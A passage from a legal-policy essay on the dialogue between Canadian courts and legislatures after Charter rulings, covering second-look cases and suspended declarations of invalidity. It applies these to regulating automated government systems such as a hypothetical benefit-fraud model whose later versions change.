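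Manfredi and Kelly also criticized Hogg and Bushell for looking only at cases in which a court struck down a law, and this criticism matters more for automated systems. Courts struck down a law in 63% of successful Charter claims between 1984 and 1992, but in 25% between 1993 and 1997, as more of the cases concerned the conduct of officials.

Hogg and Thornton answered that searching for replies to rulings on official conduct would only strengthen their case, because it would turn up more dialogue. The search would find more replies, but it would also add every ruling on official conduct that drew none, so the share of rulings with a reply could easily fall. Many disputes about public software concern how an agency used its tool, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often these disputes will lead to new legislation.

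### What later counts found

Ten years after the original article, Hogg, Thornton and Wright (2007), in *A Reply on "Charter Dialogue Revisited"*, reported on 23 further cases. They again found that a legislature that lost usually passed a new law with essentially the same objective, but courts were striking down fewer laws than before. They cited two explanations from Kent Roach: governments had begun to check bills against the Charter before introducing them, and the Supreme Court had become more deferential.

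The most recent figures cover the 30 Charter cases between 2010 and 2023 in which the Supreme Court found a law unconstitutional. Legislatures took some action in 22 of them, or 73%. Some of the other eight needed no action because the Court had fixed the defect itself by narrowing the law or cutting out a few words.

Legislatures departed from what the Court had prescribed in only two of the thirty cases (7%). They did so in 12 of 69 cases (17%) from 1982 to 2009, according to a similar test. One of the two departures followed *Canada v. Bedford* (2013), in which the Court struck down three restrictions on prostitution because they stopped sex workers from protecting themselves, for instance by screening clients or hiring guards. Buying and selling sex were both legal at the time, and Parliament responded by making buying a crime. The other followed *Carter v. Canada* (2015), on assisted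 dying. The Court had required access for competent adults who were suffering intolerably from a grievous and irremediable condition. Parliament allowed it only for those whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable.

Even this small number depends on who classifies the responses. *Redefining Legislative Compliance*, an article in the Canadian Parliamentary Review, also treats Parliament's response to *R. v. Nur* (2015), a case on minimum sentences for gun possession, as a departure from the Court's ruling. The count of thirty cases records that response as compliance.

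Organised support for the old law may help explain the exceptions. In 24 of the 30 cases, most of the interest groups that intervened in court wanted the judges to strike the law down, so a government that complied had few organised opponents. In *Bedford* and *Carter*, more groups defended at least part of the law than opposed it outright. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Parliament would be more likely to resist a ruling against a police tool if victims' groups, for example, had defended it in court.

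### Whether obedience counts as dialogue

In *Constitutionalism from the Top Down* (2007), the legal scholar Grant Huscroft questions whether the relationship is a dialogue if legislatures nearly always do what the Court says. He accepts that replies are common but finds this unsurprising, since a legislature that had a good reason to pass a law will normally want to replace it after a court strikes it down. Legislatures in the United States do the same, and people don't generally take this as proof that American courts are weak.

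Huscroft's main objection concerns who decides what a right means. Most of the replies counted follow rulings in which the court accepted the law's objective but asked for a gentler way of achieving it. Hogg and his co-authors say that a legislature must give way when it disagrees with the court's reading of the right itself. Huscroft argues that this rule leaves a legislature only as much room to reply as the judges choose to give it. Manfredi and Kelly similarly complain that Hogg and Bushell conceded that dialogue seems to need a relationship between equals, but then treated the Court's interpretation of the Charter as if it were the Charter.

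Hogg and Thornton reply that a legislature which adopts the Court's suggestion has usually chosen it from several lawful options. They admit that they did not research the debates inside government and are assuming that ministers considered the alternatives. They add that the rulings required things such as warrants for searches, standards for film censorship and voting arrangements for people away from home, none of which defeated a major policy. Hogg had criticised several of the rulings in his textbook but came to think that some had led to better law.

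Hogg and colleagues have retreated from their boldest claim. The 1997 article concluded that the democratic objection to Charter review "cannot be sustained", but two years later they wrote that they probably should not have said so. By 2007, they were presenting dialogue as a description of what legislatures do after a ruling, which gives judges no guidance on how to decide a case. Mathen doubts that the word is still useful in that sense. She takes a sentence from the 1997 article and replaces "dialogue" with phrases such as "judicial deference" and "legislative supremacy". The sentence still makes sense, but it now openly favours the legislature, which the word "dialogue" had obscured.

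The dialogue metaphor does not hold up well as a description of equal partners. But legislatures usually do act after a ruling, and they can usually keep their objective if they change their methods. That is enough for the second premise of the proposal about automated systems, which requires only that legislatures reply, even if they simply comply. For example, a legislature that requires a warrant before police run a face search has improved the rule, even if it did so only because a court ruled that it must.

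When a ruling concerns software, however, a legislature that copies the court's suggestions into a statute may also copy an outdated description of the system. The suggestions rest on the evidence in the case, which describes the system as it was when the parties prepared that evidence. The legislature would do better to treat the judgment as an account of what was wrong and find out for itself how the system now works.

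Huscroft writes that Hogg and his co-authors would let a legislature act on a reading of the Charter that conflicts with the Court's in two situations. It can use the override, or it can rely on new evidence or a material change in circumstances that makes it plausible to see the limit on a right as justified. Roach agrees, provided that the government makes a genuine, good-faith effort. The second exception suits automated systems well. If police replace a face-matching program that a court found unreliable, and tests show that the new one makes far fewer errors, the legislature can present new facts without claiming that the court was wrong.

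Huscroft would go further and let legislatures challenge the Court's interpretation whenever they think it has erred. Roach objects that elected politicians have reason to minimise the rights of people whom voters dislike, such as prisoners and criminal suspects, and that a legislature, unlike a court, does not have to hear these people or give reasons for its decision. His objection is strong for police databases and risk scores because prisoners and suspects are among the people whom public agencies most often score and search.

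### Six weeks after *Brown*, silence after *Morgentaler*

Outcomes vary widely around the averages. On 13 May 2022, in *R. v. Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down the law Parliament had passed in 1995 in reply to *Daviault*. That law removed the defence of extreme intoxication for violent offences. Matthew Brown had taken alcohol and magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary, lost contact with reality, broken into a house and attacked a woman he did not know. The Court held unanimously that people could be convicted under the law even if they had no control over their actions and no reason to foresee the danger. It added that Parliament could still punish people who had been negligent in getting so intoxicated.

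Parliament took up that suggestion in a new law that received royal assent on 23 June, about six weeks after the ruling. Under the law, a person in a state of extreme intoxication is guilty of the violent offence if they fell far below a reasonable standard of care in taking the substances. In deciding this, a court must consider whether a violent loss of control was foreseeable.

The full round was much slower, since the 1995 law stood for 27 years before the Supreme Court reviewed it. In 2007 Roach called the law an "in-your-face" reply and pointed out that its long preamble did not address whether a less drastic law would have protected the public. The Court struck the law down in 2022, in part because less drastic options existed. Parliament had consulted women's groups extensively before passing the 1995 law, but its quick reply in 2022 left room for much less consultation.

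Parliament never passed a new abortion offence after the Supreme Court struck down the old one in *R. v. Morgentaler* (1988). The government's bill to do so failed on a tied Senate vote in January 1991. Nova Scotia tried to restrict abortions to hospitals, but the Supreme Court struck down that law too in 1993.

According to Huscroft, there was no federal reply because the old law was a compromise that nobody could rebuild once the Court had struck it down. A government that wants to replace a law must reopen an argument it had regarded as settled and use parliamentary time it had meant for something else.

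Parliament's responses to *Brown* and *Morgentaler* probably differed in part because doing nothing had different consequences. The rulings themselves were alike in dealing with emotive subjects and leaving room for a new law. Without a new law after *Brown*, some violent offenders might have escaped conviction, which hardly any politician would defend. Without one after *Morgentaler*, doctors could provide abortions without fear of the criminal law, and many people preferred that to any of the proposed bills. Replying to *Morgentaler* was also a larger task. Parliament could answer *Brown* by rewriting one section along lines the Court had sketched, while an abortion law had to settle when and why the state could intervene.

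### Which kind of ruling an automated system is likely to produce

Rulings on automated systems could follow either pattern, depending on whom they affect and what those people lose. If a court strikes down the statute that lets police search driving-licence photographs, the police lose a tool they use and will ask the legislature to restore it. The record on search powers suggests that the legislature would reply, quite possibly within two years, and sooner if the only defect were the lack of a warrant requirement.

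When a company defeats a statute that restricts it, the government has a reason to act, but it may do no more than the ruling demands. Alberta's private-sector privacy law, which Clearview AI later challenged, is an example. In 2013 the Supreme Court found the law unconstitutional because it stopped a union from recording people who crossed a picket line. Alberta amended it the following year to let unions collect personal information in labour disputes. Alberta replied fairly quickly and followed the ruling, but it did not reconsider how the law should treat other people who record or collect information in public.

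Legislatures are likely to act most slowly when a court rules for the people on whom an agency uses an automated system. The agency may be able to comply without new legislation, as prosecutors did after *Oakes*, or the legislature may be content to let the tool lapse. There is little sign of a moral deadlock like the one over abortion. Lack of legislative time is a more likely obstacle, particularly if the ruling calls for a whole framework of rules on data, testing and oversight rather than a single safeguard.

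Testing the third premise requires comparing the delay with how quickly the system changes. Two years is a quick reply by the standards of the 1997 count, but a police force could replace its face-matching software more than once in that time. A reply that requires a judge's approval for every search would still fit the new version, while one that sets an accuracy threshold for the old version might not.

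### Replies made before any court has ruled

Legislatures can avoid the delay by dealing with the constitutional problem before a court does. The 11 early replies in the 1997 count show that they can do this while a case is still under way. For example, federal unemployment insurance had given adoptive parents benefits that natural parents did not get. Parliament gave both groups a reduced package in 1990, two years before the Supreme Court's final decision.

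Manfredi and Kelly warn that a legislature that fears losing in court may choose a law that is easy to defend over one that would work better. When regulating software, it might require an official to approve every automated decision because that sounds like a safeguard, even if the official has no time to examine the file.

Canada has made some of this anticipation routine. The federal justice minister must examine every government bill and tell the House of Commons if it is inconsistent with the Charter. In 2007, Roach noted that no minister had ever reported a government bill as inconsistent, and that the examination took place in private, protected by lawyer-client privilege and cabinet secrecy. Since December 2019, the minister has also had to publish a Charter statement for each government bill. The statement identifies the rights that the bill may affect and usually sets out what could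 justify the limits. It is meant to inform Parliament and the public, but is not a legal opinion on whether the bill would survive a challenge.

Bill C-34, the federal government's 2026 bill on social media and chatbots, came with a Charter statement, but a critic has predicted that part of the bill will fail. The statement cannot settle the disagreement, because the government is assessing its own bill. It does put the government's reasons on record before the law takes effect, and members of Parliament can ask for better evidence while the text is still easy to change. However, a Charter statement covers the bill as introduced, and the minister has no duty to update the statement when companies change their products.

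## When courts defer to the redrafted law

When a legislature passes a new law in response to a ruling, that law may be challenged in a second-look case. If the exchange between courts and legislature is to keep the law suited to an automated system, the judges must assess the new law on evidence about the system as it is now. They can decide the case on less evidence if they defer to the legislature, relying on its judgement instead of their own.

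### Three things called deference

Judges and scholars use "deference" for at least three practices. In deference on rights, a court accepts the legislature's view of what a right means, even though an earlier court took a different view. In deference on evidence, a court accepts the legislature's findings of fact, for example about how advertising affects teenagers or how often a program makes mistakes. In deference on means, a court accepts that several laws would have been reasonable and lets the legislature choose among them.

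Courts can defer on rights, evidence or means, and each kind of deference needs its own justification. Deference on rights makes sense only if elected politicians share the authority to interpret the constitution, which Huscroft believes and Hogg and his co-authors mostly deny. Deference on evidence makes sense if the legislature investigated the facts. Deference on means is the least controversial, because the minimal impairment step of the Oakes test already allows a range of reasonable options.

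### Complainants' records: *O'Connor* and *Mills*

People accused of sexual offences sometimes ask for the complainant's counselling or medical records, hoping to find something that helps their defence. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. O'Connor* (1995), defence lawyers had obtained an order for the complainants' entire medical, counselling and school records. No statute set a procedure for such requests, so the Court wrote one. The trial judge would first decide whether to look at the records and then whether to give them to the accused.

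The Court split five to four over how hard it should be for the accused to obtain therapy records. The majority required the accused to show that the records were likely to be relevant, and said this was not a heavy burden. The minority thought therapy records would rarely be relevant. They also wanted judges to consider society's interest in the reporting of sexual crimes, which the majority did not regard as a paramount concern.

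Parliament's reply, Bill C-46, came into force 17 months later and largely followed the minority. It lists eleven assertions that do not establish relevance on their own, such as that the complainant has had counselling or that the record may affect her credibility. The judge may look at a record only if satisfied that doing so is necessary in the interests of justice. The same rules protect records the prosecutor already holds, unless the complainant waives that protection.

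Brian Mills, who was charged with sexually assaulting a 13-year-old girl, argued that Parliament could not replace the balance the Supreme Court of Canada had struck in *O'Connor* with a different one. The trial judge agreed. In *R. v. Mills* (1999), seven Supreme Court judges upheld the whole law. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer dissented in part because he thought the accused should not have to prove the relevance of records in the prosecution's possession.

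Justices Beverley McLachlin and Frank Iacobucci, writing for the majority, did not demand "slavish conformity" with the earlier ruling. They reasoned that the Supreme Court of Canada had described one procedure that met constitutional standards, and that there might be others. They gave Parliament credit for consulting at length, considering the standards in *O'Connor*, and trying to protect people whom the legal system had often treated badly. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose a reading that made the law constitutional.

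Much of this deference is about means. *O'Connor* had not struck down a statute, and a legislature is normally free to replace a procedure that judges have devised. But Parliament had also given privacy and equality more weight against the rights of the accused than the 1995 majority had, so the Court was accepting a different view of the rights as well. Huscroft approves, because Parliament tested how firmly the Court held to a decision it had reached by a single vote. Hogg, Thornton and Wright disagreed among themselves about whether *Mills* fits their theory.

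Roach objects that the Court reconciled the rights of the accused and the complainant within section 7 and never asked the government to justify a limit under section 1. Under section 7, the person claiming the right must prove that the legislature struck the wrong balance. Roach warns that a court can reduce a right this way without acknowledging it. The burden of proof is especially important for software, as Jeffrey Ewert's failed section 7 claim against the prison service showed.

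### Prisoners' votes: the two *Sauvé* cases

Until 1993, federal law barred all prisoners from voting. That year, a unanimous Supreme Court found the ban unconstitutional in a two-paragraph ruling. *Between Here and There is Better than Anything Over There*, a comment on the litigation, quotes the Court's explanation that the ban was "drawn too broadly" and failed the minimal impairment step in particular. In response to the same litigation, Parliament limited the ban to prisoners serving two years or more. Richard Sauvé, a prisoner who had won the first case, went back to court.

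The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the narrower ban and described the case as another episode in a continuing dialogue. Manfredi (2007), in *The Day the Dialogue Died*, interprets this as a challenge to the Supreme Court either to accept the new law or to say plainly that Parliament could never take the vote away from prisoners.

In *Sauvé v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote for the majority that dialogue should not become a rule of "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again". The government conceded that the law limited the right to vote, so it had to justify the limit under section 1. It argued that the ban promoted civic responsibility and respect for the law and served the general purposes of punishment. McLachlin found these objectives vague, symbolic and unconnected to any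 specific problem. She also doubted that the ban achieved them, since excluding people from elections was more likely to weaken their respect for law and democracy. Narrowing the ban further would not have answered that objection.

Justice Charles Gonthier, writing for the four dissenters, thought the dispute was about political philosophy and that neither side could prove its position. If both positions were reasonable, he argued, Parliament's should prevail. He added that the 1993 ruling had given the impression that Parliament only needed to draw a line between more and less serious offenders. He had a point, because a court that objects mainly to a law's breadth can expect the legislature to respond with a narrower one. But Gonthier treated the case as a choice of means, whereas McLachlin questioned whether the government had any good reason to limit the right at all.

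Three weeks before *Sauvé*, in *R. v. Hall*, the Court split five to four over bail rules that Parliament had rewritten after losing an earlier case. McLachlin's majority upheld part of the new rules and called them an excellent example of dialogue. Iacobucci, dissenting, accused her of turning "dialogue into abdication". Manfredi concludes that judges can use the dialogue metaphor to support either deference or aggressive review. Roach also finds the Court inconsistent, and places *Sauvé* at one end of a spectrum and a deferential 2004 ruling, *Harper v. Canada*, at the other.

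The Charter's override does not apply to the right to vote. McLachlin took this as a sign of the right's importance and a reason for strict review. Manfredi argues instead that judges should be more cautious when a legislature cannot overrule them. McLachlin's view seems better, since politicians have an interest in deciding who can vote them out.

### Tobacco advertising: *RJR-MacDonald* and *JTI-Macdonald*

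A 1988 federal law banned almost all tobacco advertising and required unattributed health warnings on packages. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down these provisions five to four in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995). York University's *Tobacco Wars Round 2* (2007) suggests that a second court case was inevitable because of the confusion created by the judges' several overlapping opinions, the companies' wealth, and changing attitudes to smoking.

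The government lost mainly because the majority found virtually no evidence that a less intrusive law would have failed, though the majority did not demand scientific precision. Parliament replied in 1997 with a law that allowed companies to advertise information about their products and brands, but banned advertising that associates smoking with a way of life, appeals to young people or creates a false impression. New regulations also enlarged the warnings from 33% to 50% of the package's main surfaces.

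In *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new scheme. McLachlin called it a "genuine attempt" to achieve Parliament's objectives while meeting the concerns of the 1995 majority. This time the government presented "detailed and copious evidence", including some on how manufacturers promoted their products and some from new research on addiction. The trial judge's findings left no serious doubt that tobacco was highly addictive and that half of smokers would die of diseases it caused.

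The Court deferred on the choice of means as well as on evidence. It held that a warning covering half the package was within the range of reasonable sizes, partly because many other countries required warnings at least that large. It also accepted a ban on sponsorship, after evidence that manufacturers had turned to sponsoring sports and cultural events as other restrictions tightened. That the evidence included companies' efforts to get around the law is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate software whose developers also adapt.

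Yet the court gave Parliament no extra deference for having replied. This judgment is the basis for the Department of Justice's neutral position on replies. The government won because it now had the evidence and the more careful law that the Oakes test requires of any government that limits a right.

### Sex work: *Bedford* and *Kloubakov*

The court in *Bedford* ruled unanimously that the old prostitution laws endangered sex workers. Parliament responded in 2014 by making it a crime to buy sex and creating offences for third parties who profit from someone else's sex work or procure a person to sell sex. Mikhail Kloubakov and Hicham Moustaine, drivers for an escort business, stood trial for these third-party offences. The trial judge found them guilty but stopped the case because she thought the offences still kept sex workers from taking the precautions discussed in *Bedford*. The Alberta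 Court of Appeal disagreed and restored the convictions.

In July 2025, all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld both offences. The Court's *Case in Brief* (2025), a plain-language summary by its staff, explains that the judges read the offences narrowly. The ban on profiting applies to exploitation, so a sex worker can still hire a driver or a guard. The procuring offence applies only to someone who deliberately tries to induce another person to sell sex, not to someone who rents out a room or gives advice on safety. On this reading, the offences did not affect sex workers' security of the person, so the government did not have to justify a limit on that right under section 1.

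Parliament succeeded here because its law allowed the precautions that had decided *Bedford*, even though it departed from the earlier law in other ways. York University's *R v Kloubakov* (2025) similarly concludes that offences concerning the sex trade can survive if drafters carefully target exploitation. But the judgment does not endorse all of the 2014 law. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association notes in *Federal Regime Governing Sex Work a Disappointing Decision from the Supreme Court* that the challengers were not sex workers. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, which intervened in the case, adds in *Supreme Court's Decision in Kloubakov Fails to Consider Lived Realities* that the challengers contested only the two third-party offences. The Court did not decide whether the ban on buying sex is constitutional.

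Reading a statute narrowly would help less with software. A court can interpret "risk model" to mean a properly tested model, but this does not change the output of the model in use. Somebody still has to find out whether that model meets the court's definition.

### A working test of a good-faith reply

It is more practical to judge a legislature by what it did than by its "good faith", which usually refers to motive. Motive is hard to judge in a legislature with hundreds of members, and a sincere legislature can still pass a bad law. The second-look cases suggest four questions about what the legislature did. Does the new law address the court's reasons? Has the government gathered evidence to support it? Does it limit the right less than the old law did? Does it change the substance of the rejected rule, or only the wording?

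The clearest failure is the 1995 law on extreme intoxication, which repeated almost the same rule the Court had rejected. The table compares that law with the other replies.

| Reply | Dealt with the court's reasons | Evidence or consultation | Narrower limit on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complainants' records | Yes, but mostly sided with the dissent | Long consultation | No | Upheld 7–1 |
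| Prisoners' votes | Partly | Expert evidence, but no specific problem | Yes | Struck down 5–4 |
| Tobacco advertising | Yes | Extensive evidence | Yes | Upheld 9–0 |
| Sex work (third-party offences) | Yes, on safety | Not decisive | Yes, as the Court read it | Upheld 9–0 |
| Extreme intoxication | No | Consultation and a preamble | No | Struck down unanimously |

The test fits three of the five cases well. The Court upheld the records law even though it was less favourable to the accused than *O'Connor*, most likely because Parliament was protecting complainants' rights and replacing a procedure made by judges. A government defending a fraud detection model can seldom make a similar argument, because saving public money is a legitimate aim but not a Charter right.

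The redrafted law took the vote from fewer prisoners, but the court still struck it down. A legislature can therefore make a real concession and still lose because it cannot show what the remaining limit achieves. A government that banned an automated system from using a few data sources could lose for the same reason if it still had no evidence that the system caught more fraud than ordinary checks.

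Asking for a record also has a drawback. Manfredi borrows an argument from the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who studied courts that require officials to give reasons. Such courts can move by small steps from asking whether officials gave reasons to asking whether the reasons were good enough, and eventually they are choosing the policy. The fuller the government's account of the facts, the easier it is for judges to second-guess it. This worry is serious for prisoners' votes, where the disagreement is largely philosophical, but less serious for a model's error rate, which people with opposite views on welfare can measure and agree on.

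### Whether a reply should get extra weight

Hogg once argued that courts should generally defer in second-look cases, but he had given up that view by 2007. He and his co-authors then expected that a legislature drafting with a judgment to guide it would have a particularly strong case under section 1 even without deference. Roach agrees that judges should take these cases "straight up", without leaning towards either result, though he is less confident that legislatures will do the necessary work.

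Roach's defence of dialogue does not depend on courts deferring to the redrafted law. A legislature that has lost in court can present new evidence, argue that the limit serves a different objective, or use the override. He thinks the government should sometimes first ask a court whether its draft is constitutional. Judges ask questions that elected politicians tend to avoid, such as why a milder law would not be enough. His model of how to ask such questions is the first *Belmarsh* case, in which Britain's highest court ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial.

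The argument against special deference is that the Oakes test already takes into account whether a legislature has gathered good evidence and chosen careful means. Deferring further because the legislature has replied to a ruling would save only laws that would otherwise fail because the government has not justified the limit. It would also make a second challenge harder because the first had succeeded. Iacobucci made a related point in *Hall*, writing that a response from Parliament is no reason for deference unless it properly recognises the constitutional requirements of the earlier ruling.

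Manfredi and Huscroft both attack the principle from the other side. If legislatures have no authority of their own to interpret the Charter, five judges can bind every later Parliament even when four of their colleagues disagree, as almost happened after *O'Connor*. This is a fair complaint about disputed rights, but it does little to help a government that has not tested its software. A legislature may have as good a claim as a court to decide what equality means, but that does not make it right about how often a program wrongly accuses someone.

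Courts should not give a redrafted law on software extra deference just because it responds to a ruling. They should defer to the legislature on evidence to the extent that it examined relevant evidence, and on means where its choice was reasonable. Both conditions become harder to meet when the agency replaces the software after the legislature has voted.

### A study of version 1 and a challenge to version 3

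Suppose a province uses a model to flag benefit claimants for suspected fraud and suspends payments to anyone flagged. Disabled claimants prove that the model wrongly flags them more often than others. The government has no study measuring the difference and cannot explain why a milder law would not work, so a court strikes down the provision that authorises the model.

The legislature replies with a new law that requires a caseworker to check every flag before payments stop and gives claimants notice and a quick appeal. The government also commissions an accuracy study, which finds that version 1 wrongly flags 30 of every 1,000 honest disabled claimants and 25 of every 1,000 other honest claimants. Legislators consider the difference small enough for the new safeguards to handle. This is a good reply by the standards of the tobacco case.

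By the time someone challenges the new law, the agency is running version 3, which the vendor has retrained on bank records. Suppose version 3 wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 honest disabled claimants and 15 of every 1,000 other honest claimants, but nobody has measured these rates. If a tenth of honest claimants are disabled, the overall rate of wrong flags has fallen from 25.5 to 19.5 per 1,000. The agency could truthfully call version 3 more accurate, although the gap between the two groups has grown from 5 to 45 per 1,000.

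A court has no basis for deferring to the legislature's view of the evidence on the most important point, a gap of 45, because the legislature never considered it. Some of the record would still be useful. Evidence about the cost of fraud, or about what happens to families when their payments stop, does not depend on the version. How much of the accuracy study still applies depends on what the vendor changed. If version 3 only had a new screen layout, the whole study would still apply. If the vendor had changed only the score at which the model flags a claimant, the researchers might only need to rerun the same files, but adding bank records calls for a new study.

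The government could commission such evidence and might win with it. The court would then be weighing the agency's evidence for itself, which is proper under section 1 but is not deference to the legislature. Without that evidence, a trial judge cannot rely on reasoning about likely situations, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in *Mills*, where the accused had never applied for records under the new law. Judges know from experience how a colleague would handle such an application, but they cannot use that experience to predict which claimants a retrained model will flag.

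Courts can still defer in part to the legislature's choice of means. The caseworker's check, the notice and the appeal apply to every version, and a court can accept that the legislature reasonably preferred them to, say, an outside audit. But the legislature based that choice partly on the old figures. If version 3 produces far more flags, the caseworker's check protects people less, because a caseworker who might catch most errors with an hour for each flag may approve nearly all of them with five minutes. Legislators who accepted a gap of 5 might also have chosen random checks over the model if they had known about a gap of 45.

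Deference on what a right requires does not depend on the version of the software. If the legislature believes that equality permits some difference in error rates as long as a person makes the final decision, a court can accept or reject that view without examining any software. However, this is the most disputed kind of deference, and *Mills* supports it only weakly here because no other group's rights are at stake.

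The missing evidence hurts the claimants at the first stage of the case and the government at the second. The claimants must first show that the law limits their right. Proof that version 1 treated disabled people worse does not show that version 3 does, and the agency holds the files they would need to prove it. If they succeed, the government must justify the limit, and the lack of a test of version 3 should count heavily against the government, as the lack of proof did in the first tobacco case.

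Litigation also moves slowly. The final second look came about two and a half years after the new law took effect for complainants' records, nine years for prisoners' votes, ten for tobacco and more than ten for sex work. The delay did little harm in the tobacco case because nicotine was as addictive in 2007 as in 1997, and each new study added to what researchers already knew. But researchers may learn little about a later version of a model from a study of an earlier one.

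Even evidence that is current at trial can be out of date by the final appeal. In the second tobacco case, the Supreme Court ruled about four years after the trial judgment. Appeal judges normally work from the evidence given at trial, so they could uphold a law based on evidence about version 3 of a system when the agency was already using version 6. *Bedford* allows trial judges to reopen a precedent when the evidence changes fundamentally, but somebody has to bring a new case and pay for the new evidence.

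A court could avoid part of the problem by separating the statute from the agency's conduct. It could uphold the statute as authorising only models tested for unequal errors, and then rule that the agency had no authority to use version 3 before testing it. This would resemble the narrow reading in *Kloubakov* and leave the legislature's safeguards in place. It would also put the duty to produce evidence on the agency, which has the files. The agency would have to respond to the ruling, and the legislature would not need to act unless the tests showed that its safeguards were too weak.

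## Deadlines set by courts and overrides used by legislatures

Officials may keep applying a law for months or years after a court has found that it breaches the Charter. The court can allow this by issuing a suspended declaration, which makes the law invalid from a later date to give the legislature time to replace it. A legislature can also use the override to keep the law in force for five years at a time, without a court's approval. Suspensions and overrides largely determine how long people live under a faulty law, and whether anyone has to reconsider it while the software it governs is changing.

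### How courts came to delay their rulings

The Supreme Court of Canada first suspended a ruling in 1985. Manitoba had a constitutional duty to pass its laws in English and French but had used only English since 1890, so nearly all its statutes were invalid. Striking them down immediately would have left the province with hardly any law. The Court therefore kept the statutes in force for as long as Manitoba needed to translate them.

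Section 52(1) invalidates unconstitutional laws and does not mention delay. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Suspended Declaration* (2019), the source of courts' authority to let officials keep enforcing such a law is unclear. Bird, in *The Judicial Notwithstanding Clause*, compares the practice to the override because both temporarily keep an unconstitutional law in force. Bird accepts the Manitoba ruling because the alternative was lawlessness, but argues that the legal basis for the remedy has since become obscured.

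In *Schachter v. Canada* (1992), the parental benefits case in which Parliament had changed the law before the final decision, Chief Justice Antonio Lamer set out when a court may suspend a ruling. He accepted delay if immediate invalidity would endanger the public or threaten the rule of law. He also accepted it if a law's only fault was to leave some people out, because striking the law down would take the benefit away from those who already had it. But the law review article *Remedial Postscripts* (2017) quotes him calling delay "a serious matter". He added that the decision should depend on how an immediate ruling would affect the public, not on the roles of courts and legislatures.

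Judges did not keep to this. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, they have generally suspended rulings when the government had a range of policy options to consider. This looser practice suits the dialogue principle because a deadline prompts a legislative reply and leaves its content to elected politicians, but people whose rights the law breaches have to wait for that reply.

### A stricter test, with exemptions

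The Supreme Court of Canada tightened the rules in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. G* (2020), a case about a police database. In 2001 a man identified as G had his only episode of mental illness, and prosecutors charged him with sexually assaulting his then wife. A court found him not criminally responsible, and a review board later discharged him absolutely because he no longer posed a significant risk to the public. Ontario still put him on its sex offender registry in 2004 and required him to report to the police every year. Some people found guilty of the same offences could avoid the registry or leave it, for example through a pardon, but people in G's position never could.

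All nine judges found that this breached the right to equality. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for six of them, held that courts should rarely suspend their rulings. The government must show that a ruling with immediate effect would endanger a compelling public interest, and that this interest outweighs both prompt compliance with the constitution and an immediate remedy for the people affected. A suspension should give the legislature enough time to work diligently, but every additional day of rights violations counts heavily against a longer suspension. She held that the courts' authority to suspend a ruling comes from their power to declare laws invalid.

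The result was more lenient than the test suggests. The majority approved a one-year suspension to protect public safety, although it described the threat as limited because review boards do not give absolute discharges to the people who pose the highest risk. It also gave weight to the legislature's ability to write an effective replacement, which is close to the consideration Lamer had ruled out. Justice Malcolm Rowe agreed with the outcome but thought the majority's principles so vague that suspensions would continue to vary from judge to judge. He would have kept the grounds in *Schachter* and extended them only where an immediate ruling would offend another constitutional principle.

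According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case, the Court itself had not suspended a ruling in more than five years. It again suspended a ruling in *R. v. Ndhlovu* (2022), when it struck down mandatory registration on the national sex offender registry and gave Parliament a year to respond. Parliament's response became law two days before the year ran out.

The majority in *G* also exempted G from the suspension, so the police had to delete his record at once. According to the Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre that intervened in the case, this was controversial because an earlier Supreme Court ruling had discouraged judges from combining a personal remedy with a general one. Karakatsanis reasoned that people who uncover an unconstitutional law spend their own time and money on a public service, so they should receive an exemption if it is otherwise appropriate,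 unless there is a compelling reason to refuse. Justices Suzanne Côté and Russell Brown would have refused G's exemption to keep courts out of the legislature's role.

### Assisted dying: the deadlines from 2015 to 2027

The dispute over assisted dying shows how firmly these deadlines hold.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | In *Carter*, the Supreme Court strikes down the ban on assisted dying and gives Parliament 12 months |
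| January 2016 | The Court adds four months |
| June 2016 | The suspension ends on 6 June, and Parliament's new law takes effect on 17 June |
| September 2019 | In *Truchon*, a Quebec judge strikes down the requirement that a person's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, and suspends the ruling for six months |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | The Quebec court extends the federal deadline four times |
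| March 2021 | Parliament removes the requirement, but excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness until March 2023 |
| March 2023 | Parliament prolongs the exclusion until March 2024 |
| February 2024 | Parliament prolongs it again, until March 2027 |

The deadline in *Carter* led Parliament to pass a law, only eleven days late. A federal election fell within the first year, and the new government asked for six more months. The judges allowed four, roughly the time the election had kept Parliament from working on a bill. By five votes to four, they also let people who met the conditions in *Carter* ask a judge for permission to receive help in dying during the extension. This spared some people the wait, although they had to go to court while gravely ill.

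Parliament's new law excluded Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome, because neither was near enough to a natural death. The Quebec judge suspended the ruling for six months to give Parliament time to respond, but exempted both of them from the suspension, and Truchon died with medical assistance in April 2020. An election, the pandemic and slow progress on the bill led to the suspension being extended to eighteen months. Six years after *Carter*, Parliament dropped the requirement that a natural death be near.

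Parliament itself set the later deadlines on mental illness and moved them by passing short bills. A legislature needs only enough votes to move its own deadline, whereas a government that asks a court for more time must give reasons and may get less than it asked for. A statutory deadline for testing an automated system would therefore offer weaker protection than one set by a judge.

### What a delay costs when the law governs software

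Suppose a court rules against the benefit fraud model described earlier but suspends its ruling for a year, and the province runs version 3 once in that time. If the province has 20,000 honest disabled claimants and the model wrongly flags 60 in every 1,000, it will wrongly flag 1,200 of them. At the lower rate for other claimants, the number would be 300. Those who lose money may never recover it because, according to the Department of Justice Canada, courts generally do not award damages on top of a ruling that a law is invalid.

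A suspension also keeps the law in force without preventing changes to the software used under it. Ontario's registry worked in much the same way throughout the suspension in *G*, but the province could replace its fraud model during the year, or connect new data to it, and cause more harm than the judges considered when they granted the delay. A court could guard against this by attaching interim conditions, as Germany's Constitutional Court did when it ruled on police data analysis in Hesse.

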